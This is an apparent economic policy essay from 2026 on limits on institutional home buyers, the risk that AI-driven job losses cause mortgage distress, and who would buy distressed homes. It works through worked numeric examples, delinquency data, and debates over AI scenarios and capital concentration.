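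Uncertainty about the law also made it harder for landlords to raise money. Amherst, which owns about 50,000 houses, laid off more than 100 workers after the prospect of a complete ban scared off investors. Its president expects investors to need a year or two to become comfortable with the final rules, according to The Real Deal. About 30 firms with 1,000 to 10,000 houses each could suffer most, because they need to grow to improve their profits.

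The largest firms are adapting. Invitation Homes has bought a homebuilder, and American Homes 4 Rent has built more than 14,000 rental houses since 2017. Pretium plans to use the exceptions for build-to-rent, renovation and homeownership programs. In *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Jaarda, 2026), Christopher Jaarda of the law firm Holland & Knight advises that large investors may keep expanding through the exceptions and hold the houses long term.

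States may pass stricter limits. A threshold of 100 homes, the figure in Michigan, would apply to a landlord with 200 houses, whom the federal ban does not cover. Published counts of landlords' holdings differ too much to show how many more houses such a limit would cover.

### What the ban could do in a crisis

Supporters want large investors "out of the way" so that families can buy, in the words of *The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, the Senate Banking Committee's summary of the March bill. The ban can't help families much nationally in an ordinary year, because the largest landlords make only about 0.5 to 3 percent of purchases. The Dutch ban stopped small landlords as well as large ones in Rotterdam's regulated neighborhoods, where investors had been buying about a third of the homes. Under the American ban, small landlords can still buy the homes that large ones can't.

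The case for the ban is stronger in a crash. Large landlords bought heavily in cities such as Atlanta after 2008, and families rarely got another chance to buy those houses. Keeping them out could leave more houses for families whose jobs and credit recover a few years later. But if families can't borrow in the meantime, the likely buyers are smaller investors with cash, who may keep the houses just as long.

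Critics of these laws worry that they could hurt owners who have to sell. Suppose a household owes $160,000 on its home and selling costs 10 percent of the price. A large landlord offers $187,500 and a family offers $175,000. The landlord's offer would leave the household with $8,750 after it repaid the loan, while the family's would leave it $2,500 short. Without the higher bid, the household might default.

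The Dutch evidence suggests that this loss is small in a boom. It could be larger in a slump, because company buyers supported American prices after 2008. But most of those companies were too small for the new ban to cover, so the risk is greatest in places like Atlanta, where larger buyers made about half of business investors' purchases in 2012. I think critics are right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured what a ban on large buyers alone would do to prices in a crash.

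The ban may also make it harder for families who have just lost their homes to find a rental, because it restricts some of the companies most able to turn empty houses into rentals quickly. The exceptions reduce this harm, but they also let large landlords buy houses that the ban would otherwise keep for families to buy.

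## Whether AI job losses could cause mortgage distress

The new American limits on large buyers would matter most if many owners had to sell at once. For AI to cause this, it would have to displace well-paid workers who owe a large share of the country's mortgage debt, and their pay would have to stay low for years. They would also have to live close enough together for their lost income to lower local house prices. If prices held up, most of them could still sell and repay their loans, because under the double trigger, owners default only when they have lost income and also owe more than their home is worth.

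### A memo from 2028

The best-known version of this argument is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, but its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so other companies lose revenue and cut jobs too. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and share prices fall 38 percent.

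Mortgages come under strain late in the memo's scenario because displaced professionals at first keep up their payments by borrowing against their homes, drawing on retirement savings and running up credit card debt. By mid-2028, more of them are falling behind in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin. House prices have dropped over the previous year by 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin, partly because likely buyers have also lost income. Missed payments nationwide are still well below their 2008 level, and the memo presents a full mortgage crisis only as a risk for later that year.

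One of the memo's characters is a product manager who earned $180,000 a year, lost her job and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. If she had recently bought a $600,000 house with 20 percent down and a $480,000 loan at 6.5 percent, her monthly payment of $3,034 would have taken 20 percent of her old salary before tax and would now take 81 percent of her earnings. Even with the most generous modification in the earlier examples, 4 percent over 40 years, she would owe about $2,006 a month, more than half of what she makes.

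She would therefore have to sell. After an 11 percent fall in prices, the steepest in the scenario, the house is worth $534,000. Selling costs of 10 percent leave $480,600, just enough to repay the loan, though she loses nearly all of her $120,000 down payment. After a 15 percent fall, she would be $21,000 short. A wave of foreclosures among recent buyers would require a larger fall than the scenario's, or many buyers who had put down less than 20 percent.

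In the Chase records, nearly all underwater borrowers who defaulted in the 2008 crisis had lost a job or suffered some other setback. CitriniResearch therefore draws too sharp a contrast between the borrowers in its memo and those of 2008, whose loans it describes as bad from the start. But the same evidence supports the memo's main point, that borrowers with sound loans can default when they lose their income.

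Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. The firm pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was stable, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. It argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and level off later. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power than companies now use. If that demand made computing more expensive than people for some tasks, companies would keep the people.

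Citadel's other main argument is that total demand need not collapse, because higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, which company owners spend or invest. This is a good objection to a spiral that never stops, but it is less reassuring for mortgage lenders. National income can grow through gains to shareholders while the product manager has less income to pay her mortgage. Lichtenberg mentions a precedent, the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew but wages stagnated.

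The February job postings are also old evidence. AI models have kept improving since then, so the dispute is less about what the models can do than about how quickly employers will respond.

### Few layoffs, many missing jobs

So far, employers have laid off few people because of AI. Unemployment fell from 4.3 percent in February to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Even if all of those workers had owned homes and lost them, the total would be less than 3 percent of the foreclosures from 2007 through 2016.

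Neither figure is conclusive. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or cut jobs because of AI without saying so. The unemployment rate would not capture much of what CitriniResearch describes, because a former product manager who now drives for Uber counts as employed.

Many more jobs are missing for reasons other than layoffs. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios describes in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring and names AI as only a possible cause.

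In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cites payroll data showing that in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell among young workers relative to experienced workers. Employers in a New York Fed survey more often planned to retrain their staff than to lay people off.

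This difference matters a great deal for housing. Suppose a bank stops hiring junior analysts. A 24-year-old who would have taken one of those jobs works in a café instead and lives with her parents. She has no mortgage to default on, so no house comes up for sale. At 32 she doesn't buy the small house she otherwise would have. Someone else buys it, and the country has one fewer homeowner.

Suppose the bank lays off a 45-year-old manager who owes $300,000 on a house. He has to keep making the monthly payments or sell. A thousand layoffs like his could lead to hundreds of forced sales, but hiring a thousand fewer junior employees would not lead to any.

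The missing jobs could still lower homeownership noticeably. If a third of them each kept one household from buying, there would be 500,000 fewer owners, equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points of the national homeownership rate. The official rate might fall by less because it counts households, not people. The loss could also be temporary if would-be buyers find better-paid work and buy at 40, but Barr notes that people who start their careers in a weak job market often earn less for years afterward.

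If fewer young people can buy starter homes, an older owner who loses a job may have to sell for less. Employers could also move from hiring freezes to layoffs. A freeze shrinks a department only as fast as people leave, and a company that wants to shrink it faster has to lay off experienced staff, who are more likely to own homes.

Lower-paid workers may be more vulnerable than well-paid professionals. Mortgage Professional's *AI is coming for loan officers. Some will adapt. Many will not* cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 6.1 million workers are highly exposed to AI and would find it hard to adapt. About 86 percent are women, many in clerical and administrative jobs. Such workers generally earn much less than a product manager, so they probably owe less on their homes, but they also tend to have smaller savings. The loans in trouble could be smaller and more widely scattered than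 CitriniResearch imagines.

### How long pay stays low

Forbearance can help borrowers through a temporary loss of pay but not a permanent one. There is little direct evidence on how many workers displaced by AI will earn their old wage again, because most of them lost their jobs recently.

Barr sets out three possibilities. If businesses adopt AI gradually, some occupations disappear, but most workers retrain or find other jobs and real wages rise. If capabilities and adoption grow very fast, the result is a "jobless boom", in which output soars while many people can no longer find work. If progress stalls, the main risk is to the investors and lenders who paid for the data centers rather than to workers. In February, Barr thought the evidence best fit gradual adoption, and he expected the disruption to be painful but relatively short.

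A jobless boom would threaten mortgages in the way CitriniResearch describes. A collapse in AI investment could also cause people to lose their homes, but through a more familiar kind of recession, in which many workers would eventually return to similar jobs.

CitriniResearch accepts that new technology created more jobs than it destroyed for two centuries, but argues that AI could also do many of the new jobs. Citadel replies that people have always found new things to want, and that much work depends on physical tasks, relationships or legal responsibility that AI can't easily take over. Both could be right about different periods. New industries might employ everyone within 15 years, but that would be little help to a borrower whose savings last six months.

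Lower interest rates, the usual remedy for a recession, may do little about job losses caused by AI. Barr says that monetary policy can counter a temporary downturn but can't fix structural unemployment, which persists when employers no longer need workers' skills. He adds that policymakers may struggle to tell the two apart as they happen.

Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, explains why cutting rates could do harm. In a normal recession, factories and offices have spare capacity, so cheaper borrowing can raise spending without raising prices much. She says in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (Cook, 2026) that in a productivity boom, unemployment could rise while companies are producing plenty. Cheaper borrowing might then push up inflation without bringing the old jobs back. Cook suggests that education and workforce programs may be better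 suited to the problem. Heavy investment in data centers may also be keeping the appropriate level of interest rates higher than before the pandemic.

If mortgage rates nevertheless fell from 6.5 to 4.5 percent, the product manager could save about $600 a month by refinancing. But her pay has dropped by $11,250 a month, so a lender would probably turn her down. She would benefit more if lower rates allowed a buyer to pay more for her house. Rate cuts could therefore limit the fall in house prices.

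### The borrowers banks consider safest

Banks give their best ratings to people with high incomes and steady jobs, many of whom do office work that AI can also do. *The Safe-Tail Paradox* (Hurlin and Pérignon, 2026) finds that the borrowers whom scoring models rate as safest are also the most exposed to losing income because of AI. This is a problem for banks because regulators require less capital against loans rated as safe, and capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors.

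Hurlin and Pérignon designed a borrower-level stress test that estimates how much more capital a bank would need if AI made borrowers less able to repay by eliminating their jobs or lowering their pay. They applied it to a synthetic portfolio of artificial borrowers designed to resemble the French home loan market. As AI use increased, capital requirements rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest.

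The sixfold difference compares percentage increases, so it doesn't mean that the safest borrowers become six times as likely to default as the riskiest. Suppose a bank holds €1 of capital for every €100 it lends to its safest borrowers and €8 for its riskiest. Increases of 60 and 10 percent would raise these amounts to €1.60 and €8.80, and the safe loans would still need far less capital. A small rise can also be a large percentage increase when the starting point is low. If the chance of default rises by one percentage point, it triples for a borrower who started at 0.5 percent but grows by only a tenth for one who started at 10 percent.

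The test uses artificial borrowers, so its result shows only what would happen if AI lowered incomes as assumed. It is not evidence that French professionals are missing payments, and the sixfold figure may not hold for American loans. It does show a weakness in ordinary credit ratings, which are based on a past in which high earners rarely lost their livelihoods all at once. In an op-ed for The Banker, summarized in HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*, the two researchers call on banks to include in their tests how exposed borrowers' occupations are to AI.

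American lenders would have reason to do the same. CitriniResearch puts the US mortgage market at about $13 trillion. Borrowers with credit scores above 760 have taken out a large majority of recent mortgages, according to *Q3 NY Fed Report* (McBride, 2026). A high score doesn't reveal a borrower's occupation, but well-paid office workers probably owe a large part of this debt.

So far, however, most borrowers in trouble belong to other groups. McBride (2026), in *MBA*, reports these results from the Mortgage Bankers Association's survey for the third quarter of 2026. Conventional loans have no government insurance or guarantee, and VA loans are for veterans and members of the armed forces. Seriously delinquent loans are at least 90 days late or in foreclosure.

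| Type of loan | Share behind on payments | Change in a year, in points | Change in share seriously delinquent, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.73% | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| FHA | 11.74% | +0.96 | +1.97 |
| VA | 5.00% | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| All | 4.42% | +0.43 | +0.51 |

FHA borrowers are more than four times as likely to be behind on payments as conventional borrowers, and serious delinquency among them has risen about 15 times as much. The association blames wages that lag inflation, shrinking savings, growing non-mortgage debt and the end of pandemic relief. It doesn't mention AI. *FHA drives rise in mortgage delinquencies above pre-pandemic levels* (Sexton, 2026) quotes an executive at the credit bureau TransUnion who doesn't think anyone is "ringing any alarm bells right now".

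The low rate for conventional loans doesn't disprove the scenario, because high earners in it would live on savings for two or three quarters before missing a payment. Signs of strain should appear first in their other debts. Savings are shrinking and credit card balances are growing, as CitriniResearch would expect, but fewer card borrowers moved into serious delinquency in the third quarter, according to Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*. National figures could easily hide a problem confined to software engineers and consultants.

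### Whether the losses would cluster

If displaced workers were spread evenly across the country, each town would have only a few extra houses for sale. Prices would fall much further if many of them lived in the same suburbs. The scenario focuses on San Francisco, Seattle and Austin, so its crisis resembles the Texas oil bust of the 1980s, but in several cities at once.

Anderson and Kogler, in an analysis for the mortgage-data company RiskSpan, find that the largest job markets and the largest pools of mortgage credit are also the most exposed to AI. An investor who holds loans from several big cities may therefore be less diversified than it seems. They also ran a stress test on $196 billion of mortgages that fall outside the federal "qualified mortgage" standards and make up only about 1.5 percent of the mortgage market. The test applies shocks as large as those of the 2008 crisis but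 shifts them toward cities with many AI-exposed jobs. It can indicate where losses would fall, but not how severe they would be, because Anderson and Kogler assumed the severity.

Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana, Arkansas and Kentucky had the largest increases in mortgage delinquency in the third quarter of 2026. Pierson (2026) reports in *Foreclosures climb 21% in first half of 2026 as timelines shorten* that foreclosures in the first half of the year were concentrated in parts of Florida, South Carolina and Indiana. None of these states contains the cities in the scenario, although state averages could hide trouble in a few zip codes, such as those around large technology offices.

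AI job losses could also spread to places with few professionals. CitriniResearch assumes that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. If that is roughly right, restaurants, shops and builders would lay people off too. Many of those workers would have FHA loans and little equity, so they might be the first large group to lose their homes, even though AI could not do their jobs.

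### How 2026 differs from 2007

Foreclosures are increasing quickly from a low level. In August 2026, filings were up 13 percent from a year earlier and lenders took back 42 percent more homes, according to ATTOM's *Foreclosure Activity Remains Above Year-Ago Levels in August 2026* (2026). Pro Builder's *These States Saw the Most Foreclosure Activity* (2026) reports that lenders started 164,566 foreclosures in the first half of the year, up 18 percent. At that pace, they would start about 329,000 in the full year. Even if every one ended with the family losing its home, the total would be 44 percent below completed foreclosures in 2007.

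| Measure | Around the last crisis | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | About 5% at the end of 2007 | 4.0% in November 2026 |
| Average credit score on new mortgages | 719 in 2007 | Above 750 |
| Foreclosures | 592,622 completed in 2007 | 164,566 started in the first half of 2026 |
| Mortgages with negative equity | Nearly 25% in early 2010 | 1.9% in March 2026 |

Unemployment differs least between the two periods, and it was not a warning sign in 2007 either. The largest difference is in negative equity, with only about one mortgage in fifty now underwater. The comparison exaggerates this contrast somewhat because the earlier figure comes from 2010, after most of the fall in prices.

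McBride (2026), in *Q3 Update*, predicts no surge in foreclosures large enough to set off cascading price declines, because lending has been sound and most owners have substantial equity. Bank-owned homes are still scarce. Fannie Mae held 5,475 at the end of September 2026, up 22 percent from a year earlier, but in the years after the crisis it was selling about 200,000 annually.

Of McBride's two reasons, equity is stronger than sound lending. Sound lending means that borrowers had good credit and enough income when they took out the loan, but they could lose that income to AI. Equity protects owners whatever the cause of the job loss, as long as house prices hold up.

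How well it protects depends heavily on when the owner bought. Suppose the product manager's neighbor has an identical $600,000 house, bought ten years ago for $400,000, and now owes $250,000. If prices fell by a quarter, each house would bring in $405,000 after selling costs. The neighbor would keep $155,000, while the product manager would be $75,000 short. The 1.9 percent figure doesn't distinguish between these two owners, because neither is underwater today.

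If many homeowners lost their jobs to AI under present conditions, most of those who could no longer pay their mortgages would probably sell and repay their loans, though some would wait too long and lose their equity in foreclosure. A crisis on the scale of 2008 would also require home prices to fall so far that recent buyers could not repay their loans by selling, and had little prospect of earning their old salaries again.

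## Who would buy after an AI income shock, and how much

If AI job losses forced many households to sell assets, who could buy them would depend on how much money the same shock left everyone else. AI might succeed, making its owners rich while the workers it replaces lose their pay. Or investment in AI might collapse, and both investors and workers would lose, investors their money and workers their jobs.

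### If AI succeeds

A strong AI economy tends to keep borrowing expensive. Sen (2026) expects in *What a Bad 2027 for Housing Would Look Like* that continued AI spending will keep mortgage rates high. Rates were above 7 percent in October 2026, and a jump over the summer had already made homes about 7 percent less affordable for buyers who needed a loan.

In Sen's version of the boom, most people keep their jobs. If AI replaced many workers while the boom continued, families with steady pay could still bid, but higher interest rates would lower their bids. In the earlier example, a family offered $180,000 for a house and borrowed $162,000 of it at 5 percent, for about $870 a month. If the family can't pay more than that, a rate of 7.5 percent cuts its loan to about $124,000 and its bid to about $142,000.

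Wealthy households would have the most to spend. *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the richest tenth own about 88 percent of stocks and mutual funds. So far, new AI wealth has gone mainly into luxury homes in a few cities, and a California estate agent told Carbonaro that most bidders at the top of the San Francisco market offer all cash. The typical home in the city was worth $1.48 million in October, up 17.2 percent from a year earlier. A laid-off product manager who owned one could probably sell at a profit, although San Francisco prices fall in CitriniResearch's scenario. These buyers would be little help to a laid-off clerk selling a home in Ohio.

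Funds would find plenty of rich investors, but those investors could also put their money into AI companies. The fund in the bidding example needed a 7 percent return and could pay $150,000 for a house. If investors came to expect 12 percent, it could pay only $87,500.

### If AI investment collapses

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has compared the AI boom to the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, as Crosman (2026) reports in *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*. Investors had a scare between October 6 and November 20, 2026, when the Nasdaq stock index fell 18 percent and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly half their value, according to Carbonaro.

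Sen considers a bust in which stocks fall by at least 25 percent and unemployment rises above 5 percent. Rents might fall first, as landlords offered discounts to keep tenants. Mortgage rates would probably fall too, but perhaps slowly. In the summer of 2001, 15 months after the dot-com peak, they were still around 7 percent, and they took another two years to reach 5.25 percent. At that rate, the family with $870 a month could bid about $175,000 if it still had its wages.

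Sen expects few forced sales even in a bust, because tens of millions of owners have a low mortgage rate or no mortgage. House prices did not fall after the dot-com crash. These points are reassuring for a short recession, but an owner with no wage can't keep up even a small mortgage payment for long.

| Buyer | AI succeeds and displaces workers | AI investment collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Rental funds | Rich investors, but high required returns | Investors have losses; borrowing may become cheaper later |
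| Wealthy households | Large gains, spent mostly on expensive homes | Less money, except for those who held cash or bonds |
| Small landlords | Can buy with cash; loans are expensive | Can buy if they keep their savings and jobs |
| Employed families | Steady pay but expensive mortgages | Cheaper mortgages later, but a greater risk of layoffs |

After families, small landlords look like the most probable buyers in either case. They already buy far more houses than the largest institutions do. *Small investors tighten grip on entry-level homes* (Randall, 2026) reported that their share of entry-level homes was growing in June 2026. Garriga, Gete and Tsouderou found that small and medium-sized investors also increased their purchases more than any other group after the 2008 crisis. But many of these landlords depend on a salary, so a laid-off programmer with four rental houses might have to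 sell one in a slump instead of buying a fifth.

### What would hold large landlords back

Rents held up after 2008, but an AI shock could reduce what tenants can pay. If the product manager now earns $45,000 and spends 30 percent of it on housing, she can afford $1,125 a month, far less than her old house would probably rent for. Tenants like her would look for smaller homes, which could raise rents on cheap homes and lower them on expensive ones.

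Capital is also more expensive than it was in 2012. The table shows how much a fund could pay for the $1,400-a-month house if rents fell, the required return rose, or better software saved $500 a year in running costs.

| Situation | Yearly income after expenses | Required return | Fund's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,500 | 7% | $150,000 |
| Rent falls by a tenth | $8,820 | 7% | $126,000 |
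| Capital costs more | $10,500 | 8% | $131,250 |
| Both | $8,820 | 8% | $110,250 |
| Both, with $500 saved | $9,320 | 8% | $116,500 |

A listed landlord may also do better by buying its own shares. If investors value the company at $270,000 for each house it owns, but families will pay $300,000 for one, the company can sell houses and buy back shares. This gives the remaining shareholders more housing per dollar than buying another house would. Invitation Homes planned to do this in 2026, according to the property-data firm CoStar, after its share price fell by about 15 percent in six months. A stock market crash would strengthen this incentive unless house prices fell just as far.

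Starting in January 2027, the ROAD to Housing Act will also restrict purchases by large landlords, but its exceptions would still let them buy some distressed homes.

### What would help them

Large landlords now have the staff, software and contractors that the first firms had to assemble after 2008. Invitation Homes owned or managed 108,760 houses at the end of September 2026, including 15,354 that it ran for other owners, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Invitation Homes (INVH) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. An investor buying houses in the next crisis could hire such a company from the first day.

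AI could lower management costs further, but only by a limited amount. Invitation Homes had 1,725 employees in 2025, or one for every 63 houses, and spent $216.3 million on their pay and benefits, or about $2,000 a house, according to its *INVH Resident Fact Sheet Q2 2026* (2026). If AI did a quarter of this work at almost no cost, the company would save the $500 in the table, which would add only about $6,000 to its bid. The company spent two and a half times as much on improving homes and neighborhoods, and although software can schedule that work, it can't do physical jobs such as replacing a roof. The company also has little to gain from filling empty houses faster, since 97.1 percent of its established rentals were already occupied.

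There is better evidence that software helps investors choose houses. Fields (2023) describes how large landlords use algorithms to price houses and make offers quickly. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) studies the switch from paper to digital housing records, which made algorithmic valuation cheaper. Investors who used algorithms entered the market, while those who relied on their own judgment stayed but moved toward houses that are hard for an algorithm to value. The algorithmic investors bought mostly from minority owners, and Raymond suggests that human buyers may have been undervaluing those homes. After a wave of job losses, algorithmic investors could bring more bids to minority owners who have to sell, but they could also concentrate the transfer of houses in those owners' neighborhoods.

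Companies known as iBuyers use similar methods to buy houses and resell them quickly. *Dance with Algorithms* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2023) reports that they raised local home prices by 4.1 percent. But even in 2021 they bought only about 1 percent of the homes sold in the United States, according to *Algorithm as Real Estate Agent*. Zillow, one of the largest, closed its home-buying business late that year after paying more for many houses than it could resell them for. Pricing houses would be even harder in a crash, because an algorithm trained on ordinary sales would have little relevant data once most buyers disappeared.

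Software can also raise a landlord's income. Rents are about 4 percent higher where landlords adopt rent-setting programs, according to a study by Calder-Wang and Kim summarized in *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade 2026). That increase on a $1,400 monthly rent would raise the fund's limit by $9,600 at a 7 percent return. But the study covers apartments, and the Justice Department sued the leading software company in 2024 for helping landlords coordinate their rents. Most of this evidence concerns older software, so the savings from today's AI agents are still largely a guess.

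### How many homes: an illustration

A rough estimate of how many homes would pass to institutional owners multiplies four numbers:

homes transferred = mortgaged homes × share of owners losing income for good × share forced to sell × share bought by institutions.

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. About 87 million American households own their homes, and roughly six in ten of them have a mortgage, so 50 million is a reasonable round number for those with a mortgage. The share of these owners who lose income for good is an assumption, ranging from 1 percent in the low case to 10 percent in the high case. The high case would be a disaster on the scale that CitriniResearch imagines. The share of those losing income who would have to sell is also uncertain, since some have a partner's wage, large savings or a small mortgage, and it ranges from one in ten to one in two.

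The years after 2008 are a guide to the last factor. By 2015, institutions had acquired at most 2 to 4 percent of the homes foreclosed since 2007, but the largest firms bought very little before 2012. If all of the 170,000 to 300,000 houses institutions owned had come from the 2.6 million foreclosures of 2012–2015, their share would have been 6 to 11 percent. The high case uses 11 percent because large landlords would now be ready to buy from the start.

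| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgaged homes | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Owners losing income for good | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of these forced to sell | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Forced sales | 50,000 | 375,000 | 2.5 million |
| Share bought by institutions | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| **Homes transferred** | **1,000** | **15,000** | **275,000** |

In the high case, institutions would gain about as many houses as they did after 2008, or 0.3 percent of all American houses. This case may still overstate their share of the sales. Most owners have equity today, so many would sell through ordinary listings, and the largest landlords now buy few homes that way.

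The next table starts from the middle case of 15,000 homes and changes one factor at a time.

| Factor changed | Homes transferred at its low value | Homes transferred at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Owners losing income for good | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Share forced to sell | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Share bought by institutions | 7,500 | 41,250 |

Doubling any of the factors would double the result, but lasting income loss matters most because its plausible values vary most. The factors could also rise together, since widespread job losses would lower house prices and leave more owners unable to wait for a better offer.

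Purchases by institutions would account for only a small part of any fall in homeownership. In the high case, they would lower the national rate by about 0.2 percentage points if nothing else changed. If landlords of all sizes bought half of the 2.5 million houses, the rate would fall by 0.9 points. Several hundred thousand small landlords with around four rentals each would together have a larger effect than Invitation Homes.

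### Selling shares and retirement savings

Many households would sell shares before giving up a house. About 62 percent of American adults own some stock, often through a retirement account, according to a Gallup poll cited by Carbonaro. Someone who sells $10,000 of shares normally gets the market price within days, without an agent's commission or a fire-sale discount.

Retirement savings are more expensive to use because Americans who withdraw them before age 59½ usually owe a 10 percent penalty as well as income tax. If the product manager withdrew $50,000 and owed 20 percent of it in income tax, she would keep $35,000 after the penalty, enough for about eleven months of payments on her $480,000 mortgage.

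The type of shock also affects what she gives up by selling. After a 25 percent fall in the stock market, she would have to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. If AI succeeded, she would get a good price, but she would be selling an investment that could have replaced some of her lost wages.

Sales of financial assets could move more wealth than the house purchases. If each of the 5 million owners who lose income in the high case sold $50,000 of financial assets, the sales would total $250 billion, compared with about $83 billion for the 275,000 houses at $300,000 each. Yet the effect on the distribution of stocks would be small, because most households own so little of the market. If everyone outside the richest tenth sold a quarter of their stocks to the richest tenth, that group's share would rise only from 88 to 91 percent.

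### Concentration without a crisis

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI could also concentrate wealth without forcing anyone to sell. Their essay builds on the work of Thomas Piketty, a French economist who argued that wealth tends to become more unequal over time. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra machines add little without extra workers, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated more machines, each new machine therefore earned less and workers' wages rose.

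Robots that can do every job would remove this limit. Owners could keep adding robots without running short of workers, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital. Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded stocks more than 0.9. The rich also save more of their income and can invest in private companies closed to ordinary savers. These companies' share of corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

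Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, since they don't help produce computers or robots and the very rich won't want to live in them. Suppose a family's $300,000 house gains 2 percent a year, while an investor's $300,000 of AI shares gains 10 percent. After 20 years the house is worth about $446,000 and the shares about $2 million, so the family falls far behind even though it keeps its home. Forbearance and limits on institutional buyers would not change this, so Trammell and Patel propose high, progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries, and taxes on large inheritances. They also suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their savings.

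The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the share of income going to capital, but doubts that it would approach 100 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he argues that a share that high would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or returns that stay high however much capital accumulates. Land or energy could run short, and rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete. If savers want 5 percent a year and a computer chip loses 30 percent of its value annually, the chip has to earn 35 percent a year to be worth buying. Albrecht adds that as long as workers are still useful, a tax on capital also hurts them by reducing investment and wages.

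This is a strong objection to the extreme outcome but a weaker one to the concern about ownership. By Albrecht's own reasoning, capital's share of income could rise from about 30 percent to 60 or 70 percent. Households that live on wages and own only a house would still fall far behind people with large shareholdings.

Other critics question whether such a world would keep today's property rules. Zvi Mowshowitz collects several of their replies in *Dos Capital*. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that powerful still under human control and subject to 2025 property law. Tom Holden argues that what people consume matters more than what they own, and would tax consumption instead of capital. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax could support everyone in an economy that rich, if a government could still collect it, but worries that great wealth turns into political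 power. Trammell and Patel share that worry, which is one reason they want to spread ownership of capital, not only the income from it.
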